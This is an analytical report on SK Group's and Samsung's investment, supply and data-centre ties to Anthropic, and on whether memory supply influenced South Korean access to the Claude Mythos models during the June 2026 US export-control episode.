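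The two sides also disagree about whether Gulf data centres strengthen the United States. The Middle East Institute memo argues that these partnerships expand the United States' total computing capacity and help it outscale China. The damage to Amazon's data centres weakens that case, because Amazon was still reporting disrupted service in the region in September. Whether Gulf data centres add to the total also depends on what limits construction in the United States. If electricity is the limit, chips sent to Abu Dhabi might otherwise have sat in storage, but if memory is the limit, each accelerator installed there means one fewer for American data centres.

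## SK Group as supplier, investor and customer of Anthropic

SK Group, a South Korean set of legally separate companies under common control, has several ties to Anthropic. SK hynix makes memory that Anthropic's computing depends on. SK Telecom has owned Anthropic shares since 2023, has worked with its Claude models and hopes to host Anthropic in a data centre. SK Group lacks the kind of legal power that lets the United States set terms for Gulf data centres by licensing their chips, but SK hynix could use its memory supply to win favours for SK Telecom if the two companies act together. SK hynix has little reason to give anything up for its sister company if each looks after its own shareholders.

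### Who controls SK Group

SK is one of South Korea's chaebol, its large family-controlled business groups. Control runs through a chain of partial stakes, which SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share listing, describes. In March 2026, Chey Tae-won owned 17.9% of SK Inc., the holding company at the top. SK Inc. owned 32.14% of SK Square, an investment company, and SK Square owned 20.5% of SK hynix. Multiplying these stakes gives Chey's financial interest in the memory maker:

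17.9% × 32.14% × 20.5% ≈ 1.2%

Chey owns no SK hynix shares directly, but he has much more influence over the company than that suggests. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has designated him as the person who controls SK Group. He chairs SK Inc., and the prospectus lists him as chairman in SK hynix's senior management. SK Square's chief executive sits on SK hynix's board.

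SK Telecom belongs to another branch of the group. It held the SK hynix stake until 2021, when it split off SK Square. SK Telecom now runs a mobile network and is building AI data centres, while SK Square manages the SK hynix stake and invests in chip start-ups such as D-Matrix (Jeong, 2026, *Beyond Hynix*). The two branches still do business together. In June 2026, SK Telecom committed 738.4 billion won (about $480 million) to SK hynix's US AI investment company, according to *SKT, 하이닉스 美 투자법인 지분 취득…4년간 7000억원 출자* (박, 2026).

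Investors outside SK Group own about four-fifths of SK hynix. Its Nasdaq listing in July 2026 raised $26.5 billion, the largest US listing by a foreign company, according to Fortune (2026). South Korean law requires SK Square to keep at least 20% of SK hynix. The 17.79 million new shares in the offering diluted SK Square's stake to almost exactly that minimum.

### Investments and agreements since 2023

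SK Telecom's US venture arm first invested in Anthropic in May 2023, as part of a $450 million funding round. In August, SK Telecom itself invested $100 million, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $100M from SK Telecom to build AI for telecommunications* (2023). The two companies also agreed to develop a version of Claude for telecom companies that would work in Korean, English, Japanese and other languages. Anthropic said it would train the model further using feedback from SK Telecom's experts.

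SK Telecom bought another 157,189 Anthropic shares in the first half of 2026 for about 134 billion won (roughly $90 million), according to 성 (2026), in *'초대어' 美 앤트로픽 IPO 임박⋯SKT 주가 92% '껑충'*. Its chief executive, Jeong Jae-heon, said the company got the chance to invest more because it had been an early investor. He also said it cared more about continuing to work with Anthropic than about profiting from a stock-market listing (안 (2026), in *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것*).

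When Anthropic went public in November 2026, SK Telecom's stake was worth about $3.2 billion at the offer price, on a total investment of about $204 million, according to 金融界's *30亿美元浮盈之外* (2026). But a broker's estimate from June, cited by 성, put the stake at only about 0.3% of Anthropic, far too little to direct the company's decisions.

SK hynix became an investor in May 2026, when it joined Samsung and Micron in a $65 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The announcement published by GIC (2026), a Singaporean state investor that co-led the round, called the three memory makers "strategic infrastructure partners". *Anthropic's record IPO* (Lee, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK hynix each invested billions of dollars. At that valuation, even $5 billion would have bought about half a per cent of Anthropic.

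SK hynix said it had invested in Anthropic to build a relationship with a potential customer, according to 金融界. Anthropic's prospectus already lists all three memory makers as core suppliers of the HBM its infrastructure needs. Both descriptions can be right, because most of this memory has reached Anthropic inside other companies' accelerators. 金融界 reports that Anthropic has begun buying accelerators and HBM for its own data centres and expects to buy more. SK hynix could then identify which memory was going to Anthropic, so its leverage would probably grow.

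In July 2026, SK companies announced several agreements with American technology companies at a summit in San Francisco hosted by South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung. TelecomTV's *SK Group forges big tech AI alliances* gives the terms.

| Partner | Memory from SK hynix | Data centres with SK Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Long-term supply and joint development | Large AI data centres |
| Microsoft | Long-term supply | None reported |
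| Amazon Web Services | None reported | Expansion beyond a joint site in Ulsan |
| Anthropic | None reported | Memorandum on a gigawatt-scale site |

The memorandum with Anthropic only commits the two sides to discuss how Anthropic will take part. By mid-November, nobody had confirmed a contract setting how much capacity Anthropic would use or for how long, according to *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법* (전, 2026). SK Telecom is negotiating with three or four global companies and wants enough customers for its first phase by mid-2027. It plans to sign them before it raises outside money, so a commitment from Anthropic would be valuable well before the site starts opening in late 2029.

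### What studies of business groups predict

SK's shareholdings alone don't show how far its companies act as one. In *Business Groups* (1994), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a business group as a set of firms bound together, formally or informally, more closely than in a temporary alliance but less closely than in a single merged company. These bonds can include family, friendship and a sense of obligation as well as shared ownership, and groups range from those run from the top to loose federations.

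In *Business Groups in Emerging Markets* (2007), Tarun Khanna and Yishay Yafeh reviewed the economic evidence for two views of what business groups are for. In one, a group makes up for weak markets. Where investors can't trust company accounts and courts don't reliably enforce contracts, a group can move money and managers between its companies and lend a new venture its reputation. In the other, a group serves the family that controls it, which can shift profits from companies where it owns little to companies where it owns more, a practice economists call tunnelling. Khanna and Yafeh found that neither view fits every country or period.

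The first account may still apply even though South Korea has strong courts and capital markets, because the memory market of 2026 has some features of a weak market. A buyer can't always get HBM by offering the highest price, and makers choose customers partly on the strength of the relationship. A group with an existing tie to Anthropic could have an advantage in such a market.

Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990) how dealing in several markets can make promises easier to enforce. They studied rival firms that tacitly agree not to undercut each other. A firm keeps to the agreement if the future cooperation it would lose by cheating is worth more than the immediate gain. Suppose that in one market cooperation is worth 50 and cheating would bring in 20, while in another cooperation is worth 10 and cheating would bring in 30.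 If the firm dealt only in the second market, it would cheat. But if cheating in either market ends cooperation in both, it would lose 60 and gain at most 50, so it cooperates in both.

This works only because the two markets differ. If the firms and markets were identical and costs were constant, adding a second market would double both the gain and the loss from cheating, so the firm's decision wouldn't change. SK and Anthropic aren't rivals, but similar reasoning applies to informal promises between a supplier and a customer. Anthropic might keep a promise to SK Telecom because breaking it could damage its relationship with SK hynix.

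### How memory could win a favour for SK Telecom

Suppose SK Telecom wants early access to a restricted Anthropic model. Access is worth $40 million to SK Telecom and would cost Anthropic $30 million in checks, support and risk. Anthropic won't sell it for cash because it would struggle to justify the sale to its government and other customers.

Anthropic also wants an extra batch of memory and would pay up to $50 million above the usual contract price for it. A rival buyer would pay up to $35 million above that price. If SK hynix sells to the highest bidder, Anthropic gets the memory by paying just over $35 million extra. SK hynix could instead sell Anthropic the memory at the contract price in exchange for SK Telecom getting access to the model. All these numbers are invented.

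| Gain | Memory sold to the highest bidder | Memory linked to model access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $15 million | $20 million |
| SK hynix | $35 million | $0 |
| SK Telecom | $0 | $40 million |
| Both SK companies together | $35 million | $40 million |

Anthropic does slightly better with the link, and so do the two SK companies combined. But SK hynix loses $35 million, about $28 million of which falls on shareholders outside the group. If Anthropic were willing to sell access for cash, SK Telecom could buy it without SK hynix's help. SK Telecom could likewise win a data-centre lease by offering a lower rent. Memory is therefore most useful for obtaining favours that a developer doesn't want to be seen selling.

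The example also shows why economists worry about controlling families. SK Inc. has held about 30% of SK Telecom in recent years, which would give Chey a financial interest of about 5.4% in SK Telecom, more than four times Chey's interest in SK hynix. Chey would gain about $2.1 million through SK Telecom and lose only $0.4 million through SK hynix. Even if access were worth $10 million to SK Telecom, Chey would make a small net gain, while the two companies together would be $25 million worse off. The ownership structure creates this incentive, but there is no evidence that Chey has made such a trade.

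SK Telecom could compensate SK hynix, but that would probably make the arrangement public. Under South Korean law, SK hynix must get board approval for many kinds of affiliate deals above 10 billion won (about $6.5 million) and disclose them. Deals with major shareholders and certain parties related to them need the votes of two-thirds of the directors. Six of SK hynix's ten directors are independent, so the other four can't pass such a deal alone. The Fair Trade Commission can also fine companies that give affiliates "undue financial support".

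These rules work less well if no money passes between the SK companies. Formally, SK hynix would only be selling memory to Anthropic, so the board might have no affiliate deal to approve. The commission could still treat the low price as support for SK Telecom. Competition authorities might also object if SK hynix, which has half of the world's HBM revenue, made supply conditional on an unrelated favour. Either would need evidence linking the supply terms to the favour, which could be hard to find if nobody had written it down.

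SK hynix's commercial interests may be a stronger safeguard. Because memory is in short supply, SK hynix would lose little by carrying out a threat but would give up a lot of revenue by offering a discount. SK's investments also make a threat less attractive. If a dispute over memory had cut Anthropic's offer price by 10%, SK Telecom's stake would have lost about $320 million, eight times what model access is worth to SK Telecom in the example.

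### When one company's foreign ties hurt another

A company can also lose access to a model because of other companies in its group. In June 2026, the White House asked Anthropic to withdraw SK Telecom's access to Claude Mythos, a restricted model that is very good at finding software flaws, because of the carrier's alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, reports that SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. It traces the concern to other SK companies, which have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy.

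SK hynix's prospectus confirms that the group has substantial business in China. The company has factories there and owns 45% of HITECH Semiconductor, a joint venture with the Chinese company Wuxi Taiji Industry. The venture packages and tests SK hynix's chips, and SK hynix paid it 789 billion won in 2025. SK hynix has also guaranteed 701 million yuan of payments for the benefit of another Chinese joint venture.

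SK Telecom's history may have added to the suspicion. It set up a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2004 and later held a stake of about 6.6% in the carrier, which it sold in 2009. It still has about $17 million invested in the joint venture. The company told a Korean newspaper that it had no ties to China. That is not strictly true, but the remaining ties are tiny for a company of its size.

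If SK Group's Chinese business was the problem, SK hynix was the more obvious company to exclude. Yet SK hynix received access to Mythos at the same time as SK Telecom, and Tom's Hardware names only the carrier as the target of the White House's request. Officials may have worried more about a telephone network than a chip factory, or they may not have wanted to offend an important memory supplier. The public can't easily tell which, because the accusation came from unnamed officials. *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다"* (서, 2026) reports that the Washington Post relied on two such officials.

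Whatever the officials' reasons, SK hynix's position as a memory supplier did not protect its sister company. Anthropic had more to fear from its own government than from SK, as the theory of leverage would predict when a developer's home state opposes a concession.

### What the record shows about memory and model access

No published account of SK's investments or the July memorandum mentions a condition linking memory supply to the use of Claude. According to 金融界, Anthropic's prospectus warns that larger customers or competitors could lock up the memory makers' capacity, but the article does not mention a supplier demanding access to models. An informal understanding is still possible. 전 reports that confidentiality agreements cover the details of the data-centre project and the restrictions on selling SK Telecom's shares, so outsiders would be unlikely to learn of any such understanding.

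The timing gives little support to the idea that SK Group secured its relationship with Anthropic through its memory supply. SK Telecom and Anthropic became partners in 2023, when SK Telecom had money to invest and Anthropic was raising it, well before the memory shortage of 2026. After SK Telecom lost access to Mythos, there were no reports that SK hynix had delayed any delivery or threatened to. SK Telecom signed the data-centre memorandum with Anthropic the following month. SK may have judged that a threat would fail, or it may never have considered one.

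SK's case gives mixed support to the idea that business groups make up for weak markets. SK Telecom's early investment helped it buy more shares in 2026. But SK hynix doesn't seem to have needed an introduction from its sister company, because Samsung and Micron joined the same funding round and Anthropic gave all three the same title.

SK hynix's success appears to benefit other SK companies, though not through Anthropic. In 2025, SK hynix bought 4.7 trillion won of construction from SK ecoplant, a subsidiary of SK Inc., ten times as much as in 2023. SK hynix needed new factories anyway and says it deals with affiliates on terms similar to those it would give outsiders, so the purchases are not necessarily tunnelling (moving value out of a company to benefit its controlling shareholder).

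SK combines its companies' products in some negotiations. Its agreement with Nvidia, which the partners value at $500 billion, covers both memory from SK hynix and data centres with SK Telecom. SK's 2025 partnership with OpenAI also covered both. The memory supply may have helped SK Telecom win the data-centre business, although no public information indicates that the memory and data-centre parts of either agreement depended on each other. The agreement with Anthropic does not cover both.

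### Samsung as a second group

Samsung has similar ties to Anthropic. Samsung Electronics invested in the May 2026 round, and Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, agreed in July to provide Claude to about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung companies, according to Lee. That makes Samsung a large customer, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to treat it well regardless of memory supply.

Samsung Electronics also makes processors for other companies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round* reports expectations that Samsung's investment would lead to an order to design or manufacture Anthropic's own chips. Samsung could use memory to win such an order more easily than SK could, because its memory and processor businesses belong to the same company. The same shareholders would bear the discount on memory and receive the profit from the chip order, and one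 board could approve both. A favour for Samsung SDS would raise the same problem as one for SK Telecom, because Samsung SDS has its own shareholders.

LG is a useful comparison because it doesn't make HBM. Its venture arm invested in Anthropic in 2023, and its IT services company, LG CNS, adopted Claude in June 2026. In October, LG CNS became Anthropic's first South Korean "preferred partner". A South Korean group therefore doesn't need to supply scarce memory to build a close commercial relationship with Anthropic. The same may not be true of access to restricted models such as Mythos, because Anthropic offers it to far fewer organisations and the US government has a say in who gets it.

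## South Korean access to Claude Mythos, June and July 2026

Anthropic offers its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use them to find and fix software flaws. In early June 2026, Anthropic admitted several South Korean organisations, reportedly including SK hynix, its sister company SK Telecom, and Samsung Electronics. Within ten days, the US government overrode that decision, first for SK Telecom and then for every foreign user.

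### The expansion of 2 June

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 partners, who used the model Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the software of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic said it had prepared the expansion with the US government and others, and that each new organisation would have to meet its security requirements before getting access.

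The next day, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which handles the national response to cyberattacks, had joined. Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* cites a Financial Times report that Samsung, SK hynix and SK Telecom were in the same group. SK Telecom announced its membership that day. According to Insight's *SKT, 앤트로픽 '클로드 미토스' 접근권 확보* (2026), it planned to check its mobile network and AI services for weaknesses but did not say which systems it would check first or whether the tests would involve customer data.

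The ministry was already seeking access in May, when it was pursuing both Glasswing membership and a wider agreement with Anthropic. DigitalToday reported that an official expected the agreement to advance once the company opened a Seoul office in June. Kim reports in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government* that the ministry also joined OpenAI's equivalent programme for governments in May, which offers a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

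### The White House's objection to SK Telecom

SK Telecom kept its access for nine days at most. The fullest account of the American side comes from two unnamed officials who spoke to the Washington Post. As 서 summarises their account, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos early, and the government approved them. Anthropic later disclosed that it had also given access to about 50 others. The White House asked for their names and found a South Korean telecom company that it suspected of links to China. Officials took this as a sign that Anthropic could not properly control who used a high-risk model.

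The two lists add up to about 161 organisations, close to the size of the June expansion. If they describe the same group, Anthropic gave nearly a third of the organisations access before the government had seen their names. SK hynix may have been among the 111 that officials had already approved, which would explain why the White House objected to SK Telecom but not to SK hynix, despite SK hynix's larger Chinese business. Nobody has published either list, so this is only a guess.

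The Washington Post did not name the carrier, and all three of South Korea's large mobile operators denied involvement. LG Uplus said it had never applied for Mythos, and KT said it had found nothing unusual in its dealings with Anthropic. SK Telecom said that nobody had verified the officials' claims and that it had no ties to China. Wired then identified the company as SK Telecom, whose own business in China is tiny. None of the published accounts describes evidence that anyone in China used Mythos through SK Telecom.

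Anthropic complied with the White House's request immediately, although according to Wired nobody had threatened it with export controls. It lost little by complying, because SK Telecom was one of about 200 partners and had barely started using the model. Refusing would have antagonised the government, whose cooperation Anthropic wanted for the whole programme. Anthropic had much more to lose from the next demand and did not accept it as readily.

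### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then told US officials that its researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, because US export law can treat giving a foreigner in the country access to controlled technology as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. *How a warning from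 Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first use of US export controls to halt an AI model that the public was already using widely.

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. Other officials said the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to cooperate. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic said it would obey the order but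 called it a misunderstanding, and argued that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

The Washington Post's sources said the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks. The order therefore looks less like a sudden last resort, though the administration may have prepared it while hoping not to use it.

It is also unclear how much the dispute over SK Telecom contributed to the decision. According to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, the White House lost confidence in Anthropic because of both that dispute and the report about Fable 5's safeguards. Tom's Hardware treats the two as separate disputes. The timing suggests the safeguard report was the immediate cause, because Amazon's chief executive raised it with officials only a day before the order. SK Telecom had lost its access by then,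 so the government did not need an order to remove it. The earlier dispute probably made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances.

A third explanation also involves China. Semafor reported that US officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had gained access to the model, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. Anthropic presumably meant the talks about the order, since the White House's earlier request about SK Telecom was based on alleged ties to China.

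The order reached South Korea early on Saturday. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported that it had blocked KISA, Samsung and SK Telecom. The report included SK Telecom because the company's earlier removal had not yet become public. As written, the order covered only Anthropic's two new models. South Korean partners might therefore have kept the older Mythos Preview, unless Anthropic had already replaced it with Mythos 5, but South Korean reports described a complete loss of access.

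Anthropic went ahead with opening its Seoul office on 17 June and signed a memorandum with the science ministry on the safe use of AI in the public sector. It also named SK Telecom among its South Korean partners, so it evidently wanted to keep the business relationship. Chris Ciauri, who runs its international operations, would not discuss the lost access, saying "We are not going to comment on Project Glasswing at this point," according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic opens Seoul office amid U.S. AI restrictions*.

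### Who got Mythos back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, first to a group of American organisations. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

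The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also tightened Fable 5's safeguards, which made them block more harmless requests. Some of the commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government, so not all of them were concessions. Even so, the government had changed deployment decisions about who could use the models, when, and with which safeguards.

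SK Telecom had lost access to Mythos before the order and for a different reason, so lifting the order may not have restored its access. HuffPost Korea's *미국 정부 앤트로픽 클로드 수출 통제 해제* (2026) reported on 1 July that the South Korean members of Glasswing, including SK Telecom, would recover their access, but it did not mention the White House's earlier request.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is much more cautious. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the other domestic and international partners. In a short update on 1 July, it said that access to both models was "now restored", but did not say for whom.

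| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos for US partners | Mythos for KISA, Samsung and SK hynix | Mythos for SK Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Not yet released | Available | Access announced or reported | Access announced |
| Just before 12 June | Available | Available | No reported change | No access |
| After the order of 12 June | Unavailable | Mythos 5 unavailable | Mythos 5 unavailable | No access |
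| 26 June | Unavailable | Mythos 5 back for some | Waiting | No access |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Mythos 5 back for some, perhaps more | Return reported but not confirmed by Anthropic | No confirmed return |

None of SK Telecom, Anthropic or the US government seems to have publicly confirmed that the carrier regained access to Mythos in June or July. The end of the export controls removed a legal obstacle but not the White House's objection to SK Telecom. SK Telecom could use Fable 5 from 1 July, like any other customer.

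### South Korean calls to use chips or build domestic models

A science ministry official said publicly that the ministry was checking the facts and discussing possible responses, with the Office of National Security coordinating. Experts outside government were more willing to say what South Korea should do.

Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University's School of Cybersecurity, told Nam that the United States now treated advanced AI as a military-grade asset and would share it only with countries it trusted. "Ultimately, no advanced AI model can operate without semiconductors," Lim said, and advised South Korea to use its strength in chip manufacturing to become a trusted partner with continued access.

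This sounds more like a bargain than a threat. Lim did not propose withholding memory, and expected that South Korea would also have to meet very strict cybersecurity standards. But a promise of more memory would not address the White House's complaint, which concerned SK Telecom's alleged ties to China. South Korea might have to offer tighter checks on its companies' Chinese business, which could be costly for memory makers with factories there. A reliable memory supply could still give US officials a reason to negotiate over such checks instead of excluding a company.

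Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI policy, recommended that South Korea keep cooperating internationally while strengthening its own capabilities, because a similar cut-off could happen at any time. The country already had a national project to develop its own foundation models, the large general models that developers use to build other AI products. Lim thought that replacing the leading foreign models with these would be extremely difficult, and valued the project more as support for the domestic industry.

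In a Korean-language article, 윤 (2026), in *미국산 AI 차단에 날벼락"…韓 보안 진영, 독자 'AI 방패' 만든다[미토스 수출통제②]*, reported that the cut-off had alarmed the security industry, which planned to build an independent "AI shield". By September, the government was developing a cybersecurity foundation model, which the press nicknamed "K-Mythos". The Korea Information Security Industry Association wanted to contribute the expertise of 340 security companies, according to 김 (2026), in *KISIA 회장 "한국, 보안 잘하는 나라...정부가 좋은 고객돼야*, also in Korean.

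The cut-off strengthened the case for these projects, but at least one was planned before it. On 4 June, eight days before the order, ETNews reported that the same association planned to launch a domestic version of Glasswing that month. The project's stated purpose was to defend against AI-assisted attacks, a threat South Korea would face even with uninterrupted access to Mythos.

A good enough domestic security model would protect South Korea against another order of this kind. But it would probably run on accelerators from Nvidia or another American designer, which the United States can also control. Buying from a different American developer would offer even less protection. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

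Anthropic predicted in early June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. If so, South Korea would have more sources to choose from, although attackers would too. About 100 security professionals argued in an open letter against the controls that such models were already "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. By their argument, losing access to Mythos would have harmed a country less than the political reaction suggested.

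French and British politicians also called for greater independence from American AI. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that other countries could unplug infrastructure they controlled.

### The part played by memory supply

The five questions for identifying leverage give different answers for South Korea's memory and for US export controls.

| Question | South Korean memory | US government |
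|---|---|---|
| Who controls what? | SK hynix and Samsung make most HBM, but it mainly reaches Anthropic inside other companies' accelerators | The Commerce Department can give Anthropic orders directly |
| What did anyone withhold or threaten to withhold? | No reported delivery or contract | Permission to serve foreign nationals |
| What did anyone ask for? | The science ministry sought access to Mythos, with no reported link to memory | SK Telecom's removal, then a fix for Fable 5 or its withdrawal |
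| What did Anthropic do? | It admitted KISA and the South Korean companies | It removed SK Telecom at once, obeyed the order under protest and made security commitments |
| What else could explain its decisions? | Security needs, SK's and Samsung's investments, and the South Korean market | For some commitments, Anthropic's existing plans |

The case that memory supply played a role is strongest for the decision to grant access. Samsung and SK hynix received access to Mythos within weeks of investing in Anthropic. Kim, a journalist, interprets their inclusion as a natural extension of that relationship, but neither Anthropic nor the companies have described an exchange.

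Anthropic's selection criteria explain much of the list without supplier pressure. Both memory makers sell worldwide, and hardware was one of the sectors Anthropic wanted to add. KISA supplies no memory, yet it joined in the same expansion after the ministry had worked with Anthropic for weeks.

The criteria explain SK Telecom's access less well. It serves tens of millions of people in a country of about 52 million, so an attack on its network alone would not affect 100 million. But Anthropic applied that estimate only to "most" partners, and SK Telecom's ties to Anthropic began before the memory shortage. Although its competitors are not among the reported members, LG Uplus says it never applied, so its absence, at least, doesn't show that SK Telecom got special treatment.

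Anthropic also had commercial reasons to treat South Korea well. The country ranked 12th of 116 in Claude use per person, and Anthropic was about to open its office there.

Memory supply could also have influenced Anthropic's decision without giving anyone leverage. If hackers shut down an SK hynix factory, the loss of HBM would hurt Anthropic and its cloud providers. Anthropic therefore benefits from helping its suppliers find flaws in their software, whether or not they ask. Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led security initiative* similarly presents the companies' membership as protection for the chip industry.

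Memory supply had not protected SK Telecom, and it did not protect the memory makers SK hynix and Samsung, which the 12 June order did not exempt.

The order in which partners regained Mythos 5 is the most useful evidence because it shows who got priority when access was scarce. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored access only to American organisations, and in its statement it grouped the South Korean memory makers with the other international partners still waiting. The reported reasons for lifting the controls were Anthropic's commitments and improved safeguards. No published account mentions memory chips or pressure from South Korea, although governments can negotiate privately.

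Even a determined memory maker would have had difficulty changing the result. Anthropic could not lawfully give Mythos 5 to a South Korean company while the order applied, however much memory it stood to lose. Stopping deliveries would also have worked too slowly, because it would have affected only new capacity and the controls ended after 18 days. A threat to cut next year's supply could have put pressure on Anthropic sooner, but the memory maker would also have had to persuade the White House.

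## What South Korea has asked for in return for memory

South Korea's government and its two memory makers have bargained fairly openly with American AI companies. OpenAI signed agreements with Samsung and SK in October 2025. President Lee Jae-myung held a summit in San Francisco in July 2026, about three weeks after the United States lifted the order that had cut off South Korean access to Mythos. Both times, the South Korean side mainly sought investment, orders and accelerators. No public account describes it asking for a say in who may use a model.

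### OpenAI's letters of intent

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix would expand their production of memory for its Stargate data centres, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month. A wafer start is one wafer entering production, and a wafer is a round slice of silicon, 30 centimetres across, on which a manufacturer builds hundreds of chips at once. The amount of finished memory would depend on the yield (the share of chips that work) and on how much of the silicon went into high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

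The companies described the target slightly differently. SK Group (2025) presented it as OpenAI's demand for "up to 900,000" wafers of HBM a month, which SK hynix would prepare to meet. Samsung expected to meet part of the same demand alongside SK hynix, according to Sixteen:Nine's *OpenAI and Samsung Sign Agreement to Build Global AI Infrastructure* (2025), so adding the two companies' figures together would double-count demand. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* says the order would probably mix HBM with ordinary memory.

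The 900,000 figure is very large. The table uses capacity estimates from *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), SK's comparison with the HBM industry, and the 40% estimate for world output.

| Capacity | Wafers a month | 900,000 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, February 2026 | 620,000 | 145% |
| Samsung, February 2026 | 680,000 | 132% |
| Both companies | 1.3 million | 69% |
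| All DRAM makers, 2025 (implied) | about 2.25 million | about 40% |
| All HBM production, 2025 (implied) | under 450,000 | over 200% |

Neither company could have supplied that much alone, and together they would have had to give OpenAI more than two-thirds of their capacity. Kim Yong-beom, President Lee's policy chief, said at the time that OpenAI wanted the 900,000 wafers in 2029, which left four years to build factories.

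OpenAI had not bought the wafers. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) calls the full rate a production target, not a binding order. Burch assumed that OpenAI was buying them and suspected it of taking far more than it needed, perhaps to make memory too expensive for people to run AI models on their own devices. Burch estimated that a complete 10-gigawatt Stargate would take about 3 million wafers, less than four months' supply at the full rate, though the article's own figures for each circuit board imply only half as many.

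SK hynix's agreement was a letter of intent, which records what two companies intend to negotiate. Such a letter can contain binding clauses, for example on confidentiality, but it usually obliges nobody to buy or sell. The companies have not published the text, and SK's announcement left the volumes and other arrangements to later talks. Without a volume or a price, neither side would have much to enforce. The letters still gave OpenAI an early place in the memory makers' plans, and investors added more than $30 billion to the two makers' combined market value in a day, according to the Chinese-language 凤凰网's *奥特曼突访韩国会见三星SK高管 为星际之门锁定HBM产能* (2026).

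OpenAI's commitments to South Korea in return were even less definite. It agreed with the science ministry to "evaluate" sites for data centres outside the Seoul area, with SK Telecom to "explore" building one, and with three other Samsung companies to "assess" further capacity. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Forms Infrastructure Alliance with OpenAI* described SK Telecom's project as a centre in the south-west dedicated to OpenAI. The news aggregator Particle News' *OpenAI signs LOIs with Samsung, SK on memory supply* reports that officials expected two joint-venture centres to start at only 20 megawatts, a fiftieth the size of Stargate UAE. Samsung and SK also said they would look at using ChatGPT in their own businesses, which would make them OpenAI's customers as well as its suppliers.

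### Altman's return a year later

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arrived in Seoul on 30 October 2026. It was his first visit in a year, and he had postponed a trip planned for June, according to a report by 박 (2026), *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화*. The next day, he met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, and executives from SK hynix and SK Telecom.

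By then there was little memory left to buy. Samsung had just said it had no more HBM to sell for 2027, and SK hynix said firm contracts and continuing negotiations accounted for its production through 2029. Wang (2026), in *Sam Altman meets with Samsung, SK as memory crunch deepens*, adds that suppliers' growing commitments to other AI customers had raised the stakes for OpenAI.

Neither memory maker seems to have announced a firm volume for OpenAI, and there is no public report of a finished OpenAI data centre in South Korea. Korean memory reaches OpenAI inside other companies' accelerators, but Chey said at the July summit that OpenAI had urged SK to supply it directly, as AsiaOne's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026) reports. This suggests that the 2025 letters had not already secured the memory.

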